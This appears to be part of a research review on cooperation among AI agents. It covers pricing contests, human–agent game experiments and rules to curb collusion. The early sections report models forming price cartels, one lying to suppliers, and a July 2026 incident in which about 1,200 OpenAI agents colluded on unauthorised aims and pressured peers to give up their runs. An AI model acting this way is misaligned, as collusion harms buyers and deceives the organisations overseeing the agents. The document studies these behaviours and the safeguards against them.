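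If the management had granted GPT-5.6 Sol's request, it would have punished a seller for charging less. An overseer that enforces every agreement among agents can therefore make a cartel more stable. In this case the management did not respond, which probably helped buyers.

Cartels do not always need an outside enforcer. Futurism reported in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* that, in an earlier contest, Claude Opus 4.6 got its rivals to coordinate and the price of bottled water rose to $3.

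Models also differ in whether they try to collude. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that only Claude Fable 5 initiated price collusion in a contest with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Opus 5.5, released after Opus 5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, although it still lied to suppliers. Changing the model can therefore reduce collusion without new penalties. Knowing the law seems to matter less. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against it, but later moved towards similar arrangements.

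These contests involve few games, and the opponents change from one to the next. Inc. Russia reports that the models knew they were in a simulation and that the researchers consider the results too limited for a firm comparison of models. Still, the contests show that agents will propose cartels without being told to, and that the same profit motive can lead them to break the agreement.

### Agents that gave up their own runs

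Agents can cooperate against the organisation that runs them, whereas a colluding pricing agent may serve its own principal well and harm only outsiders. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately cooperated on unauthorised aims, and how some gave up their own runs for the group.

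Reciprocity does not easily explain this sacrifice. An agent whose run has ended cannot receive help in return, and no later partner will recognise it. Some agents, though, risked little. Wijk and colleagues found that those recruiting volunteers looked for agents with little of their budget left, and many agents in the group had impossible tasks. An agent that expects to fail anyway loses almost nothing by helping, but this doesn't explain why it would help, or why others took a real risk.

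Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University, suggests three explanations in i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) and stresses that all three are hypotheses.

One possible explanation is agreeableness. Developers train models to be helpful, so an agent may give in when others keep asking. In one case Rubin highlights, an agent first questioned whether the sacrifice was worthwhile and went ahead only after repeated encouragement. Wijk and colleagues also found that recruiters sometimes applied considerable pressure. But other agents volunteered, which is harder to explain as giving in.

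Rubin also points to the text that models learn from, which contains many examples of solidarity and self-sacrifice. This fits the general inclination to help "peers" that Wijk and colleagues noticed in the agents' reasoning. The explanation is difficult to test, though, because all language models learn from such text and many do not behave this way. In the free-help experiment described earlier, o3 withheld information that it could have shared without any loss to itself. Human writing also contains plenty of betrayal, so the explanation is incomplete without a reason why the agents followed the examples of solidarity instead.

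The remaining explanation is training on group reward. Suppose five agents each have a 20% chance of completing their own task. One can give up its run to gather information that raises the others' chances to 40%:

| | Nobody gives up | One agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score of the agent that could give up | 0.2 | 0 |
| Expected score of the group | 1.0 | 1.6 |

During training, rewarding each agent for its own score discourages the sacrifice, while rewarding every agent for the group's total encourages it, because the sacrifice raises that total by 0.6. An agent trained on the group's total might keep making such sacrifices in settings where agents don't share a score.

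OpenAI has said that it trains agents to work together, and that it believes earlier cases of unauthorised collaboration during training began as a generalisation from that training. This is the most direct evidence for any of the three explanations, but it concerns collaboration in general. Agents can train together without sharing a reward, and OpenAI's statement does not establish that these agents shared one.

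The explanations may all be partly right, but they lead to different predictions. If agreeableness is the main cause, agents should rarely sacrifice a run unless another agent asks. If training on group reward is the main cause, agents should do it more often as the benefit to the group grows, and models without that training should do it less. If the main cause is human text, models from different developers should show the tendency even without training in groups. An experiment could separately vary whether another agent asks and how much the group benefits, while keeping the agent's sacrifice the same.

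### Stopping collusion without stopping cooperation

Keeping agents apart to prevent this kind of cooperation would also stop them from agreeing on catch limits in GovSim or choosing the stag in a stag hunt. It would not have stopped the market division in the Cournot experiments, where the agents had no way to send messages. Requiring competing firms to use different models would not have helped either. With no governance, the mixed pairs averaged a grade of 3.22, slightly higher than the 2.98 for pairs running on the same model.

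More specific rules also have costs:

| Rule | Collusion it targets | What it may block or miss |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise specialisation | Dividing the market | Blocks each firm from concentrating on what it makes most cheaply |
| Penalise output that stays too similar | Firms holding output at a shared level | Blocks equal competitors from settling at the same equilibrium |
| Refuse to enforce agreements between competitors | Cartels that need an outside enforcer | Misses cartels that members enforce themselves |
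| Compare prices with a competitive benchmark | Any agreement that raises prices | Misses collusion if the overseer's estimate of costs is too high |

The two honest firms in the first example would break the second rule, because both make 40 units every round. The choice of penalty also matters. When the software used by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suspended one of two firms, the other had the market to itself until the suspension ended, which could hurt the buyers the rule was meant to protect. The software suspended a firm only 12 times, and it refused 244 other suspensions because the suspicious pattern had not lasted long enough.

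A price benchmark comes closest to measuring the harm. In the two-product example, it would flag both ways of charging $70 and allow the firms that specialise but charge $57.50. But the overseer needs to know demand and each firm's costs to calculate the competitive price of $63.33. Regulators usually have to estimate these figures, which experimenters already have.

Rules could also depend on whom the agents work for. Agents with the same principal could share plans freely, while agents of competing firms could exchange only what a delivery or a joint project requires. This would separate most useful teamwork from price-fixing, but it would not have helped in the July incident, where all the agents worked for the same company. There, the overseer also had to check whether the company had authorised the agents' shared aim.

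## Which findings from human experiments carry over to AI agents

Suppose people and AI agents both contribute half their tokens, on average, in a public goods game. Some people may give everything and others nothing, while each agent gives exactly half. Allowing punishment might then raise the people's contributions by changing what the free-riders do, but have no effect on the agents.

It helps to ask separately whether agents reproduce average human results, whether they do so for the same reasons, and whether a rule that works for people also works for agents. Most studies address only the first question.

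### Matching average results

*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) has the widest comparison, covering 121 games. Three small open models played the same one-round games that more than 500 visitors had played at a games festival in Barcelona. Players always earned 10 points each if both cooperated and 5 each if both defected. Depending on the game, a player who defected alone earned between 5 and 15 points, and one who cooperated alone earned between 0 and 10. The games therefore included prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and games in which cooperating was always best.

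The last column below is the square root of the mean squared difference that the paper reports:

| Player | Average cooperation | Correlation with people across games | Typical gap from people in one game |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 0.89 | 18 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57% | 0.79 | 25 points |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 0.70 | 30 points |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 0.78 | 31 points |

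The equilibrium prediction comes closest to the overall human average but differs most from human behavior in individual games, so the overall average is a poor test of similarity to people. Llama followed the human pattern better than the equilibrium prediction did. Qwen was closer to the equilibrium prediction (a correlation of 0.93) than to people.

Llama's result depends heavily on how the researchers collected its answers. When they asked only for a choice, its cooperation looked almost random. The human-like pattern became clear after they asked for step-by-step reasoning and used Qwen to filter out responses with logical errors. They had also revised the instructions several times, until the models' answers seemed plausible. This is a reasonable way to simulate people, but nobody filters a deployed agent's choices this way.

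The match may not extend to other games either. Bin Tareaf found that Llama 3.1 8B cooperated in 94% of rounds in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where people's averages usually fall between 20% and 50%. None of the 12 open models in that study fell within the human range.

In the public goods game, the models behaved more like people at the start than at the end. Eight of 11 models contributed close to the human average of about half the endowment in the first round. People's contributions then fall to about 15% by round ten, and no model matched this drop. Seven models contributed more at the end than at the start, three stayed level and one declined. A simple program that bases its contributions on what others gave before came much closer to the human pattern, falling from 48% to 7%. Teo also found that contributions by Qwen 2.5 models stayed flat or rose at every model size.

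### Similar groups, different individuals

A group of agents can show the same trend in cooperation as a human group even when the individual agents behave differently from people. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) tested this by repeating a large human experiment with LLM agents in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*. Players were connected in a network, and each chose one action per round to play against all their neighbours. In each pairing, a player got 7 points if both cooperated, 10 if only that player defected, and 0 otherwise. The prompts used the names "green" and "brown" for the two actions.

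The researchers first tried nine open models on a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each. The models differed widely, and Llama 4 came closest to the human average, so the researchers used it for the rest of the study. They also tested an uneven network of 604 players, who had between 2 and 16 neighbours, and versions of both networks that reshuffled everyone's neighbours each round. The table shows the average cooperation rate, with the standard deviation between individuals in brackets:

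| Network | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, same neighbours | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Uneven, same neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Grid, reshuffled | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven, reshuffled | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

The agents' cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as people's did, though some of this agreement comes from choosing the best of nine models. Individual behaviour was much less similar, with people differing from each other far more than the agents did in three of the four networks. As a baseline, the researchers simulated players who all cooperated at random with the same probability, the human average. In at least two of the networks, these random players matched the spread of human behaviour better than Llama 4 did.

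The agents also reacted to their neighbours differently from people. People's chance of cooperating changed roughly linearly with the number of cooperating neighbours, with separate lines for players who had just cooperated and those who had just defected. The agents' responses were often steeper, and on the fixed grid, agents that had just defected responded in the opposite direction. The typical error for agents on that grid that had just cooperated was 40 percentage points. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random reduced it to about 26 points.

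These differences matter to anyone who uses agents to predict the effect of a new rule. Suppose an organiser wants to know whether adding a few reliable cooperators would encourage the rest to cooperate. The answer depends on how players respond to cooperative neighbours, which is where the simulation was least accurate.

One reason for the narrow spread is that all the agents ran on one model. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), a review, reports that LLM choices in these games typically cluster around a single peak, while human choices have several peaks, which suggests distinct groups of people. A thousand runs of one model are therefore more like repeated answers from one person than answers from a thousand participants.

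### Compromise without give and take

Two partners may also reach a compromise in different ways. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared 800 agents running on Llama 3.3 70B with 764 people in a foraging game. Players chose among nine locations, each offering more food than the last but a higher risk of capture by a predator. They played 120 rounds alone, then 60 with a partner, in which the pair foraged at the midpoint of their two choices. After each round together, both players divided the credit for a harvest or the blame for a capture.

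Agents without assigned personalities varied only about half as much as people in their attitudes to risk. To create disagreements, the researchers told some agents to be cautious, some neutral and some bold.

Partners moved towards each other in both populations, but the details differed:

| Measure | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who moved further | The bolder partner | The more cautious partner |
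| Response to the distance from the partner | −0.371 | −0.076 |
| Response to the partner's last move | −0.147 | −0.016 (not significant) |
| Estimated weight on the partner's outcome | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Credit claimed minus blame accepted | 0.081 | 0.031 |

(The negative numbers in the second and third rows indicate movement that closes the gap or answers the partner's move.)

People made concessions in response to each other, whereas the agents moved closer without clearly responding to what their partner had just done. Bolder locations also paid more, so the cautious agents may have moved mainly because moving raised their own earnings. Okada and colleagues found that agents were more likely to compromise when doing so increased their reward.

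People and agents both showed a self-serving bias, claiming more credit than blame, though the bias was smaller in agents. People who had taken more risk than their partner accepted more of the blame when the pair was captured. Their risk-taking was linked more strongly to blame after a capture than to credit after a harvest, while the opposite was true for agents. People who gave more weight to their partner's outcome also showed less self-serving bias, but in agents this relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for the distance between partners. An overseer who asks agents who was responsible for a failure may therefore learn little about how they will work together next time.

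The study tested only one model, and the assigned personalities may have made agents unusually rigid, because an agent told to be cautious has a reason to ignore its partner that most people do not have.

### Published experiments in the training text

Agents can also match human results because the models learned from text about the experiments. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) points out that tests using named games such as the prisoner's dilemma cannot separate recall from reasoning, because the solutions appear thousands of times in training text.

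This text could push a model toward what people did or toward what game theory recommends, since it describes both. In a game where players choose a number from 0 to 100 and try to match two-thirds of the group's average, the equilibrium is 0 and people guess about 37. According to a 2025 study that Teo cites, leading models guessed about 18. They could have been recalling the theory or expecting the other players to reason further than people do.

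Hiding a game's name only partly prevents a model from relying on memory. Cera Palatsi and colleagues replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with letters after noticing that game-theory vocabulary led models to recite familiar scenarios. They argue that memory cannot explain Llama's choices in 320 further games with payoffs that nobody had tested on people. Llama could not have memorised human results for these games, but it could still have applied a remembered rule to the new payoffs. There are also no human data yet to show whether Llama predicts how people would play them.

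A stronger test is to change the payoffs so that the familiar answer becomes a mistake. In the ultimatum game, people often reject offers below about a third of the total. Bin Tareaf altered the game so that a responder that rejected an offer got 40 points out of 100 instead of nothing, so it should reject anything below 40 and accept anything above.

| Offer | Best choice in the ordinary game | Familiar human choice | Best choice in the altered game |
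|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Accept | Often reject | Reject |
| 37 | Accept | Usually accept | Reject |
| 45 | Accept | Accept | Accept |

Offers between about 33 and 40 are the informative ones. When Bin Tareaf showed 12 models the same series of offers, only a small version of DeepSeek-R1 set its threshold correctly. It was also the only model trained specifically for reasoning. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, as if it were applying the human threshold. Qwen3-8B accepted everything, including 10 points when it could have had 40, which looks more like a failure to respond to the game at all.

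Behavior in last rounds gives similar evidence. Teo found that Qwen 2.5 models cooperated less in fixed-length games than in open-ended ones, but did not defect when told that a round was the last. Yet the last round is the only reason to cooperate less in a fixed-length game. Teo concludes that the models had learned to associate this type of game with less cooperation and were not reasoning backwards from the end. In Bin Tareaf's tests, three of ten models did defect in the last round, although the altered payoffs gave them no reason to.

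However, memory of particular experiments cannot explain everything. In *AI Forecasting*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate the answers of representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and accuracy stayed high for unpublished experiments. So a model can learn general patterns of human behaviour from text and apply them to something new. But GPT-4 was imitating people on request, and an agent that can predict how people would respond to a fine will not necessarily respond that way itself.

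Most of the models in these tests are small. Larger reasoning models may respond better to changed payoffs, but that would not necessarily make them behave more like people.

### When copies choose alike

People in a group have different habits and information, but agents running on the same model with the same prompt don't, so they have trouble when they need to do different things.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, tested this with two simulated servers. Server A had recovered from an outage and could process six jobs per round, while server B could process two. The public status report still listed A as unavailable. In the main test, nine agents each had one unfinished job and one round left. All nine saw a record showing that A had just completed a job.

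If *m* agents choose A and *b* choose B, the servers complete

min(*m*, 6) + min(*b*, 2) jobs.

| Agents choosing A | Agents choosing B | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 6 |
| 7 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 |

GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every job to server A and left server B almost idle, so they completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite used both servers but sent about two-thirds of its jobs to the smaller one, and completed 4.9 jobs.

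Self-interest does not explain the crowding. If eight agents choose A, the ninth has a two-in-three chance of success there but is certain to succeed at B. Each agent was told to get its own job done, so an agent that expected the others to choose A should have chosen B. But if all nine reason this way from the same information, they all choose B and complete only two jobs.

Agents that cannot communicate can partly solve this problem by choosing at random. If each picks A with about 74% probability, the group completes 7.4 jobs on average. No model reached that average with only the shared record.

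Ezaki and colleagues then added a number to each agent's prompt without explaining what it was for. Sometimes all nine agents in a group got the same number, and sometimes each got a different one. The table shows the average number of jobs completed:

| Model | No number | Same number for all | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.0 | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.0 | 5.5 | 7.3 |
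| GPT-6 Luna | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The same set of numbers appeared in both conditions, and Sol and Gemini chose A almost equally often in each, so the gain came from differences within the group. Haiku ignored the numbers until the researchers told agents which numbers should go to which server. Haiku then followed the rule exactly, and the group completed 7.5 jobs.

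This problem is separate from the lack of reputations. The numbers had to differ between agents, but they didn't need to last beyond the round or reveal anything about past conduct. Using several models would not necessarily have helped, since four of the five preferred the same server. The loss also disappeared when only six jobs remained or the agents had another round, because A could then handle all the jobs.

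The study shows that agents can waste a shared resource even when each acts on correct information. It had no human participants, so it does not establish that people would have spread out better.

Similarity can also help agents, for example when they must agree on a name and already favour the same one. In Bin Tareaf's naming games, agents usually saw the available names in the same order. When each saw a different order, seven of eight models still converged every time but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. Fast agreement among copies is therefore weak evidence that they negotiated a convention the way people would have to.

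### Which rules work for agents

A rule can work for agents that behave nothing like people. A large enough fine deters any agent that maximises its tokens, and a model that plays close to the Nash equilibrium may respond to the fine more reliably than a human-like model. But a human institution may work differently for AI agents even when their average contributions are similar to people's. In the experiment with two groups described earlier, Llama-3.3-70B contributed about as much as people did, but it relied on rewards where people relied on punishment.

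The table compares the human and agent results for each mechanism. "Lasting identity" means a name or record that links an agent's conduct across encounters.

| Mechanism | People | AI agents | Does it need a lasting identity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | In Kamei's experiment, cooperation was 62% when people could recognise past partners and 33% when they could not | Raised cooperation in CoopEval, but long histories lowered it in many other tests | Yes, for as long as the partners keep meeting |
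| Talk | Talking before play can help groups coordinate | One-word messages were enough in a stag hunt, but agents could exploit promises in a public goods game | Not to agree on a plan, but yes to hold an agent to past promises |
| Punishment | Raised final contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens out of 20 | Punishment by fellow members often had no effect or lowered contributions | Not within a round, but the agent must remember the penalty or learn of it from its prompt |
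| Reputation | People tend to help those who have helped others | Written gossip raised cooperation in all eight models tested, while bare records did less in CoopEval | Yes |
| Being watched | Small effects on average, and none in some experiments | Small models cooperated 4–12 points more when told that future opponents would see their choice; the effect of an overseer who only watches is unknown | Not for an overseer who is present, but yes if the agent is protecting its record |
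| Equal division | People offer just over 40% on average in the ultimatum game, most often exactly half | Average offers ranged from 8% to 68%, and some models paid equal shares even when there was nothing to gain | No |

The finding on communication in humans comes from research on weakest-link games that Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) review in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*. Weakest-link games and the stag hunt are both coordination games, so the similarity between people's and agents' results there is weak evidence about social dilemmas.

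Punishment carries over worst, partly because agents often punish the wrong players and do not contribute more after a punishment.

Repetition and reputation can work for agents, but unlike equal division, they depend on conditions such as stable names and a shared understanding of what a record means. Human groups usually have these already, whereas operators have to supply them for agents.

Researchers can test whether a rule carries over to AI agents by trying it on the models and prompts that the operator plans to deploy. They do not need to make the agents human-like first. Including several models would show whether the rule works only when all the agents respond alike.

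### People and AI in the same group

Many groups will include both people and AI, so a rule also has to work when people know some members are AI. Two experiments from 2026 seem to have conflicting results on how people react.

In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) placed 236 people in public goods games, each with three human players and one simple program. They told some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. The program always contributed everything, always contributed nothing, or matched the previous average. Each player had 100 tokens per round for ten rounds and saw only the group's total contribution.

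Contributions were 0.4 tokens lower with the AI label, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.75 tokens lower to 2.95 higher. That whole range is within the 5 tokens the researchers had set as the smallest difference that would matter, although they chose this test after registering the study. People responded to what the group had contributed before, whatever the label. The label also made little difference to how likely they were to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma afterwards.

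Atella-Suri and Kube studied people who could not use AI themselves. They told one set of participants that nobody in their group could use it, and another set that some of the others might. Everyone had 20 tokens and played each game once, without seeing what the others did:

| Measure | Nobody may use AI | Others may use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the public good | 9.53 tokens | 7.39 tokens |
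| Effort in a weakest-link game (out of 20) | 12.62 | 10.40 |
| Contribution they expected from others | 7.79 tokens | 7.28 tokens |
| Contribution they thought others would consider appropriate | 8.64 tokens | 6.61 tokens |

The paper reports the first difference as a reduction of about 29%, but 2.14 tokens is 22% of 9.53. Expected contributions did not fall significantly, but what participants thought others would consider appropriate did. This suggests that the possibility of AI use weakened the perceived norm more than it changed people's forecasts. Participants also felt less close to group members who might use AI. About three-quarters of participants still gave more when others gave more, but this tendency was weaker in the AI condition.

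Their caution was partly justified. When the researchers asked two models for advice on the public goods game 100 times each, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing 95 times. Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing nothing 43 times and contributing everything 54 times.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the results. Mutzner and colleagues' participants could watch the group's total for ten rounds and adjust to it, so any initial suspicion had time to fade, whereas Atella-Suri and Kube's participants had only their expectations to go on. Mutzner and colleagues' participants also knew that only one player was an AI, while Atella-Suri and Kube's could imagine several people taking selfish advice and keeping the proceeds. Because Mutzner and colleagues showed only totals, nobody could single out the AI and treat it differently.

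The results are also closer than they look, since a real drop of 2% or 3% of the endowment would fit both. The standard deviations that Atella-Suri and Kube report imply a 90% interval of roughly 1% to 20% of the endowment for the drop, and Mutzner and colleagues' interval allows a drop of up to 3.75%.

Neither experiment covers groups in which most members are AI. Mutzner and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Makovi and colleagues in which people cooperated less when they believed all their partners were machines. Allowing punishment raised cooperation, but not to the level of human groups. Allowing both punishment and rewards closed the gap. A rule that carries over to a group with one AI member may therefore need strengthening as AI members are added.
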